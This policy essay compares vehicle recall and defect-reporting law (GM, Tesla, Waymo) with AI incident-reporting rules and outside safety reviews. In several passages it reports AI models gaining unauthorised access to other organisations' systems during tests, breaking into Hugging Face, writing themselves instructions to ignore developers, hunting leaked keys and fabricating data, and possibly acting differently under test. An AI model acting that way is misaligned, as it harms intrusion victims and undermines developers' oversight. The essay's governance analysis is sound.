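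If the evidence is strong enough, NHTSA opens an investigation and demands documents from the maker. It may also run its own tests and question other makers. It does this to determine whether there is a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA can order a recall, but makers usually start one first. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but conducted only 88 formal investigations.

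A maker must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The report identifies the affected vehicles and explains the risk and the planned remedy. The maker must notify owners within 60 days of filing the report, even if the remedy is not ready, and must repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the regulation on these duties, also prohibits the sale or lease of new vehicles with the defect.

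For at least six quarters, the maker reports how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA can open a "recall query" if it doubts the remedy is adequate, and a "timeliness query" if it suspects the maker reported too late.

Federal law does not require owners to get recalled vehicles repaired, and makers typically repair about two thirds to three quarters of them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that completion rates varied considerably, but that NHTSA had not consistently used its data to find out why some recalls had higher rates than others. NHTSA also had no authority to warn prospective buyers that a used car had a defect.

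The number of repairs does not measure how many crashes a recall prevents. In 2011, the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by about 0.8% to 1.6%. A modest effect is plausible because most crashes do not involve vehicle defects.

### Approval before sale

In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Since September 2020, EU law has also required national authorities to test some vehicles already on the market. Lawmakers added these checks after Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests, and the cars polluted more on the road. An AI model may similarly behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The European Commission can order vehicle recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

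Software updates complicate this system because they change a vehicle after its approval. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, requires manufacturers to record software versions and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they need a new or extended approval. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems. The draft combines audits before approval with monitoring once the systems are in use. The working party's parent body planned to vote on it that June.

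Requiring approval before an update lets an outsider stop a bad one, but it can also delay an urgent repair. A sensible compromise for AI would let the provider restrict the system immediately to contain a harm, and require approval only before the provider lifts the restriction.

### Ten years at General Motors

General Motors (GM) had evidence of a dangerous ignition switch about ten years before it recalled any cars. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of its running position, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2004. In 2005 the company rejected a repair that would have cost about a dollar a car, and instead told dealers to advise drivers to take heavy items off their key rings.

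GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that staff had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience because they did not realise it disabled the airbags. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it filed reports of wrong doses under "answer quality" and never asked what users did with the answers.

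In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. This made it harder for investigators to see why newer cars had fewer of these crashes. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family discovered the change by comparing switches. AI providers can avoid this problem by assigning a new version number to every change, including small edits to the system prompt.

NHTSA also missed the defect. Its staff considered investigating in 2007 and 2010, but the agency decided against it both times. In May 2014 GM paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late. This was the legal maximum at the time and equal to about two hours of GM's revenue. NHTSA began restructuring its defects office in 2016, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2023).

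### Tesla's remedy reached almost every car

Software updates can greatly increase the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, which steers and sets the speed while the driver supervises, might not prevent misuse. It sent the fix as an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

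NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could determine when the hazard became visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of these, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact.

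NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that the agency closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a recall query at the same time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. When NHTSA's testers obscured the camera that monitors the driver, they found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. One part of the remedy was off by default, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2024), doubted that there was much analysis showing the changes would improve safety.

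Twenty crashes after the remedy do not show that it failed, because the crash rate might still have fallen. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy. The number of crashes was also uncertain, because Tesla's cars mostly sent data only about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record.

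The share of harm that a recall prevents is roughly

q × e,

where q is the share of use that moves to the repaired version and e is the share of harm that the repair stops in that version. If 75% of cars get a perfect repair, the recall prevents 75% of the harm. If 98.8% get a repair that works half the time, it prevents only 49%. This assumes that repaired and unrepaired cars were equally dangerous beforehand. A hosted chatbot can reach a q of almost 100% within a day, so its provider should mainly report evidence about e.

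Over-the-air repairs also make it harder to distinguish a recall from an ordinary update. NHTSA asked Tesla why updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes were not part of the recall. In another case, it closed an investigation of Tesla's remote driving feature after the company improved the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the incidents were too rare and minor to warrant further action. Closing the investigation seems proportionate, but if a company fixes a serious fault without a recall, outsiders have no official record to check the repair against.

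### Waymo's repeated repairs

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its cars, so it can stop or update its whole fleet much as the provider of a hosted chatbot can. It has still had trouble making repairs last.

In September 2025, a software update made some Waymo cars pass stopped school buses because the software wrongly determined that the cars were blocking another vehicle and should move. Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But Waymo cars passed school buses again in Austin in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating. That November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was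 complete.

Waymo also had trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in six incidents in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided on a recall in June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began updating the cars on June 16 and began to resume freeway service on June 25.

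The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway service nationwide. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its self-driving cars.

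One Waymo recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. It still had no remedy on November 30, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

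Stopping freeway service contained the problem. The June repair is harder to judge without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways before and after it. The later incidents may also have had a different cause. Waymo's June report describes the software changes but gives no test results. A few weeks without incidents would have been weak evidence that the repair worked, because the incidents came in groups. If Waymo had published a closure test before reopening the service, outsiders could have judged whether the repair was ready.

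NHTSA lets companies start a recall before they have a finished remedy. When Waymo recalled cars that could drive onto flooded roads, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps as interim measures. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy. AI regulators could copy this by having a provider report a fault as soon as it has contained it, and keeping the case open until the provider has removed the cause.

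### When the clock starts

The five-day deadline covers only a small part of the delay between the first sign of a defect and the report.

| Case | First sign | Decision to recall | Report to NHTSA | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | By 2004 | January 31, 2014 | February 7, 2014 | About ten years |
| Waymo and school buses | September 22, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | December 10, 2025 | 79 days |
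| Waymo and construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | 62 days |

GM reported exactly five working days after its committee decided on the recall. If the reporting deadline is counted from the decision, a company can gain time by deciding later.

*FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), a reply from NHTSA, records that the truck maker International Harvester disputed this deadline as early as 1971, asking for 15 days instead of five working days. Under the regulation, the period starts when a maker determines that a defect is related to safety. NHTSA describes the duty more strictly, as starting when the maker "knew or should have known" of the defect. The stricter reading is better because a company cannot escape the deadline by refusing to decide. But the regulator then has to work out what the company should have known, often long afterwards and from the company's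 own documents.

The school-bus case shows that a repair and a recall can follow different timetables. Waymo decided on October 30 to send out an urgent correction, but its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December 2. All the cars had the new software by then, so the wait did not prolong the use of the old version, though it did delay the public explanation of the fault. An earlier explanation might have helped schools and police recognise further cases.

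The delay would be more harmful if the provider did nothing until it reported. Suppose the chatbot's provider takes 60 days to decide that the wrong doses are a safety defect and another seven to report them, and only then turns on the filter. At two people a day, 134 would fall ill, 120 of them before the reporting period began. Shortening the reporting period from seven days to one would spare 12 people, while shortening the decision from 60 days to ten would spare 100.

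The deadline should therefore run from an event the provider cannot easily postpone, such as the second credible report of a wrong dose or the approval of an emergency correction. Managers might then avoid investigating complaints or describe urgent corrections as routine. A "should have known" standard reduces the incentive to ignore complaints, and auditors can check what engineers wrote when they approved a correction. An early deadline would also produce more false alarms, so the first notice should be short and easy to withdraw.

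### Who pays for a repair

Free repairs remove one reason for owners to delay, but because makers pay for them, makers have a reason not to recognise a defect. GM's case shows that a company may not think even a cheap part is worth replacing if it treats the fault as an inconvenience. If makers must pay for repairs, a regulator therefore needs the power to decide that a defect exists when the maker disagrees.

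An update to a hosted AI system costs its users nothing, but it can be expensive for deployers. The bank with the customer-service assistant may have to repeat weeks of tests before it can safely use a corrected model. If the bank has to pay for those tests, it has a reason to stay on the faulty version. A contract could require the provider to pay for retesting after a safety repair, or to offer a narrow correction to the version the bank already uses.

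### What would count as a defect in AI?

Vehicle law can cover misuse as well as broken parts. In 1975 a US appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures caused by foreseeable abuse by owners. Tesla's recall was also about misuse. An AI provider should therefore not be able to dismiss a harm just because its terms told users to check every answer.

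General-purpose models still have no agreed standard for what counts as a defect. A car that stalls on a motorway has clearly failed, but people disagree about whether a chatbot that comforts a lonely user for six hours has failed or succeeded. Any large model will also make some mistakes, so treating every wrong answer as a defect would put every model under permanent recall. But a standard that counted only a high overall error rate could miss a rare but deadly fault.

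A product can also be safer than the alternative and still have a defect. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it is still unacceptable for them to pass a stopped school bus. A chatbot might prevent many medical errors and still need a repair because it recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug.

Regulators could start with a short list of clear failures, such as recommending more than the official maximum dose or deleting files without permission. They could then rate other failures by frequency, severity and whether users can notice them, as NHTSA does. Where no absolute standard exists, they could compare providers. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers attentive with loose limits on the use of Autopilot. Such comparisons would miss a fault that all chatbots share.

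### Copies that nobody can call back

The provider of a hosted model can correct it for all users at once, if necessary by rolling back to an earlier version. This is faster than any vehicle recall, but a bad fix spreads just as quickly. It is usually safer to contain the harm for all users immediately and then release the permanent fix in stages, as Waymo did with its school-bus update.

A recall is much less effective for an open-weight model than for a car. Cars have identification numbers and registered owners, but no register lists everyone who has downloaded a model. People also retrain models, compress them, combine them with others and publish the results under new names. The original provider cannot count or repair these copies.

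One reply is that hosting services, such as websites that distribute models and cloud companies that run them for customers, can do some of what the provider cannot. A law could require them to stop offering a faulty version, warn the accounts that downloaded it and direct users to a corrected one. Cloud companies could also replace the faulty version they run, first giving customers time to test the new one unless the harm was urgent.

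Suppose the chatbot's model is also available for download, and people have 20 million conversations a day with it on other computers. The painkiller fault is in the weights and makes two of these users ill each day. If half of all use moves voluntarily to a version that fully fixes the fault, one person a day still falls ill. If cloud companies that handle 70% of the use have to replace the model, and half of the remaining use moves voluntarily, three people fall ill every ten days.

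Recalls work for accidental faults because most users want the repair, but they work badly for misuse. If a faulty safeguard lets people get help with a weapon, those who want that help are the most likely to keep the old version, so correcting even 99% of copies might prevent very little of the harm. Hosting services can recognise exact copies by their checksums, but a small change to the weights produces a different checksum. A recall may also fail to reach private copies and services in other countries.

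Staged release protects better against faults that the provider can find in time. The provider could first offer the model only through its own service, where it can monitor use and make corrections, and publish the weights months later. Even a fault as rare as the painkiller one would probably appear within days if monitoring were good. But the provider cannot learn from a hosted trial what people will do after they remove the safeguards or retrain the model, so it would also need to test modified copies.

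Delaying publication of a model's weights also delays the benefits to users. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient data on its own computers, correct a fault without waiting for the provider, and continue using a version the provider has retired. These benefits may well justify publishing the weights of a model whose likely faults are mild or repairable. But if a fault could help someone kill thousands of people, the provider should not count on a recall when deciding whether to publish them.

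## Reporting incidents and submitting to outside review

A car maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the regulator. AI providers now have similar duties in the European Union and California, and will soon have them in New York. The AI rules leave out many ordinary harms and most near misses. They also depend on what the provider chooses to look for, so someone else needs to check its work.

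### Reporting deadlines compared

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and the European Commission's code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models. OpenAI has also set its own targets for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, said the industry had no framework with explicit standards for disclosure (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

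| Rule | Event | Clock | Recipient | Follow-up | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above | As above |
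| | Death | 10 days | As above | As above | As above |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above | As above | As above |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Provider investigates, corrects the fault and completes any partial first report | Formally August 2026; little effect before December 2027 |
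| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No fixed schedule | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined broadly as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No fixed schedule | January 2027 |
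| OpenAI's voluntary targets | Misaligned behaviour by a model, including in training | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | The public | May issue a first notice before the investigation ends | September 2026 |

The New York row reflects the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with lawmakers in December 2025. Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, already formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

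The American laws are aimed at catastrophes. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

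The painkiller fault fits none of these, even if one of the overdoses is fatal. Under the European code, the provider would have to report a death to the AI Office within ten days and a serious illness within 15, if the chatbot's model is one of the most capable on the market. The code also counts indirect involvement, and the model wrote the answer that the user followed, though the provider might object that the fault was in a search tool. The 14 people in the example recovered, so it is debatable whether their illnesses were "serious".

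Even the shortest of these deadlines is too long for reporting alone to protect anyone. At two illnesses a day, 20 people would fall ill during the ten days the code allows for reporting a death, or two people if the dose filter were on. Containment therefore has to come first, and a provider should start it without waiting for an authority's reply.

### What starts the clock

Under the code, the period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The provider does not need proof, because the duty also applies if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". Suppose a chatbot user dies on March 1, the family writes to the provider on March 20, and staff find the conversation on March 24. If the letter names the chatbot and the dose, it probably gives the provider reasonable suspicion, so the report is due on March 30. A provider that counts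 from the day it found the conversation would file on April 3.

A provider could delay becoming aware of an incident by not reading the letter that reports it. The code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. The support desk therefore becomes part of the reporting system and needs staff who recognise when a message describes a possible death.

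Months can pass before a developer becomes aware of an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The fourth, from January, was found in August in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. A five-day reporting deadline that runs from awareness would have started about seven months after that incident.

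OpenAI's first disclosures show a similar gap. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents six reports of behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, nearly a year before the disclosure, so some of the behaviour seems to have gone unnoticed for months. Better monitoring would have helped more in these cases than faster reporting.

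OpenAI's own deadline also depends on how it classifies an incident. Any employee can flag one, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Cases that need a "larger investigation", typically because they are complex and involve other organisations, have no published time limit. These may well be the cases that outsiders most need to hear about, although OpenAI can issue an early notice. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the decision stays inside the company.

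### What a report contains

The European code lists nine kinds of information for incident reports. Seven belong in the first report: the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The other two, which can follow later, are a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. If the provider does not yet know something, it records that.

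For the painkiller fault, the first report might state that 14 people fell ill in seven days after the chatbot recommended ten times the right dose, that a filter now blocks dose questions, and that engineers are looking for the cause. It might also suggest that the authorities warn poison centres. An update four weeks later would add that an import script had mixed up two tables and that engineers had corrected it, and would give the date when the closure test would finish. The root cause analysis has to cover the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed, so "a technical error" would not be enough.

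California asks for much less. A report there gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An official reading it would not necessarily learn why the incident happened or what the company planned to do about it.

The code is weakest at the end of the process, because it sets no deadline for resolving an incident. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and an incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to rectify the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the related risks. A provider could send monthly updates for a year without repairing anything. It could also declare the incident resolved after a repair that doesn't work, since the definition doesn't require a test. An AI Office official who received the painkiller report should therefore ask for evidence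 that the incident was resolved, including how many conversations the provider monitored and how many harms its classifier was likely to miss.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a good test of the thresholds because it was alarming but caused no reported injuries. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

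The event falls within the European code's second category, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches and explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. In California, officials said that the incident did not meet the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is understandable, because three of the California law's four categories require death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth could arguably fit a model that gets around its developer's controls, but it requires deception and evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

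Whether the incident was reportable under the European code depended on how far the models got. If someone had stopped them at the edge of the test environment, the same weakness would have led only to a near miss. Under the code, providers report a near miss only if it is part of a pattern connected to an actual incident, so whether regulators heard about the problem would have depended on luck.

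In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) reported on another OpenAI incident, involving a German wiki, and found that the code had no deadline for events of that kind. Most of the six cases OpenAI disclosed later that month would probably have had no deadline either. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable e-mail accounts, and made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. It's possible that nobody was hurt, but another developer would want to know about either case before testing a similar model.

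### GovAI's proposals

In a GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and from AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting played little part. Kara recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The July incident and all four of Anthropic's happened during tests, so a rule limited to products on sale would not cover some of the most informative failures.

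Near misses are much more common than incidents, so the rule would need a threshold. Suppose that for every person who falls ill after a wrong dose, ten others are given a wrong dose but notice the mistake. The chatbot's provider would then have 20 near misses a day, or about 600 a month, and separate reports on each would overwhelm the authority. A monthly count with a few typical examples would be enough for harms of this kind. The provider should report a near miss that could have killed thousands of people separately, within days.

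GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not currently require. Outsiders examined the July incident, but their investigations were voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI thinks they left important questions unanswered. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model. It investigates aviation accidents but neither writes the safety rules nor sells aircraft. A similar investigator for AI could examine whether the regulator, as well as the company, had missed a warning.

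Two of GovAI's recommendations concern evidence. The first is better attribution, so that the victim of an intrusion can find out which AI agent was responsible and who was running it. Otherwise, the victim may not know whom to contact, and the provider may never learn that its model was responsible. The second is that lawmakers specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts for further incidents only because it had stored them. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for a model to review more closely, and the search found no other case as serious as the first four.

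Finally, the brief recommends that developers plan their repairs, that someone check whether they carry them out, and that the whole industry learn the lessons. This would close the largest gap in the current rules. OpenAI's models built a new message board within days of the first repair, but a regulator that only counted reports would have considered the matter closed.

### Burden, confidentiality and liability

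Companies can reasonably object that reporting takes staff away from handling the incident. An event like the one in July could soon require a report to Brussels within five days and, if it met New York's threshold, another to Albany within 72 hours. But under the code, providers need to give the information only to the best of their knowledge, and a team that is handling an incident competently will write most of it down anyway. Regulators could reduce the work further by accepting one another's forms. Only a few companies would have to do this work.

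Reading the reports is probably a bigger burden than writing them. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with 200 for the Act as a whole. They also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier, because staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines. If reports of near misses arrive faster than officials can read them, the duty to report will mainly produce unread records.

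Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone make it happen again. Reports may also contain trade secrets or a victim's private data. These are reasons to give the authority a complete report and publish a separate summary, which can omit dangerous details. OpenAI allows security, legal and disclosure obligations to delay publication. Such a delay needs an end date, because a company can nearly always find something confidential in an embarrassing report. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and plans an anonymised annual summary from 2027. This protects companies well, but there are so few developers that the summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

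Then there is liability. A candid root cause analysis is useful to anyone who wants to sue, so the company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible. The code treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, but a court outside the EU need not care. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R on average, including lawsuits. Let d be the chance that the incident becomes known anyway and F the penalty for having hidden it. Looking only at money, the company does better to report if

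R < dF.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With a one in ten chance of discovery, hiding an incident costs at most $100,000 in fines on average, and a single lawsuit can easily cost more. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the same chance of discovery makes the average cost at most €30 million.

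A safe harbour, which GovAI suggests trialling, would lower R by protecting companies that report early and candidly. Aviation again offers a precedent. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, except for crimes and accidents. An AI safe harbour should likewise leave companies liable for harm, so that the people who took the wrong dose can still claim compensation. A provider that reports a fault and then fails to repair it should lose the protection.

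A safe harbour does not raise d, the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident. If they cannot discover one, a company loses little by staying silent, however generous the terms for reporting. Reporting rules therefore depend on outsiders being able to inspect the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its risk report of August 2026. In the report, the company claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and their best guess was that it was correct.

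The reviewers agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That argument will no longer apply when a more capable model arrives, whereas good safeguards might still work. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The result is weak evidence of safety if those methods would give much the same result in a dangerous case.

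The review also shows that access to internal documents can change reviewers' conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they relied on that one document and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but not whether the evidence was complete.

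Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which speaks well of both parties. But readers would not have learned of the review if Anthropic had vetoed it, so the reviews published under such terms could give a more favorable picture than the full set of reviews conducted.

METR had better terms for its next assessment, which concerned AI's growing role in Anthropic's own research. It received a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible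 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on that evidence instead of examining it themselves. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It is unclear whether the review influenced the statement, but the review had already put a competing assessment on the public record.

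Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its security incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company, but with narrower access than the promise suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the work and the choice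 of partners because OpenAI acted voluntarily.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

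Reading a sample of transcripts should be enough to reveal a badly designed test, but not to rule out rare misbehaviour, because there is too much material. Suppose outsiders had read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random from the 481 million that Anthropic searched. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, the chance of finding at least one would have been about one in 12,000. Assessors looking for rare events should therefore test the company's search tools and monitors, for example by planting known cases, instead of reading a sample themselves. METR has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. It will also look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

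Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the work's conditions and limits publicly as essential. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

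Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours from appearing as findings, but assessors often learn things in conversation that they would not learn from the records. An assessor who heard over lunch about the message board that OpenAI's models used before the July incident would have had to find it in the logs or wait for OpenAI's confirmation before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report that it declined.

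Transluce is more restricted and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore hear least about the models it has most reason to worry about, since internal models are often a company's most capable and models under test caused the July incident. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can put pressure on management, but outsiders may never know if it fails to act on a serious warning.

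*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, which makes sense when publication would help an attacker. There is less reason to delay a finding that a test is poorly designed, because nobody can exploit it in the same way. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent a slow repair from holding up publication indefinitely.

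Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its work to a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it should not count as independent oversight.

### What the European rules add

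Signatories to the European code are expected to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The evaluators should be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. They receive suitable access, which may include the model's internal activations, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time, and the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. The provider may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

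A provider can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since the provider judges who is suitable, the AI Office should ask to see the rejected applications. The code's rules on these evaluations give the evaluators no right to publish. Their results reach the AI Office through the provider's own report, and the provider publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

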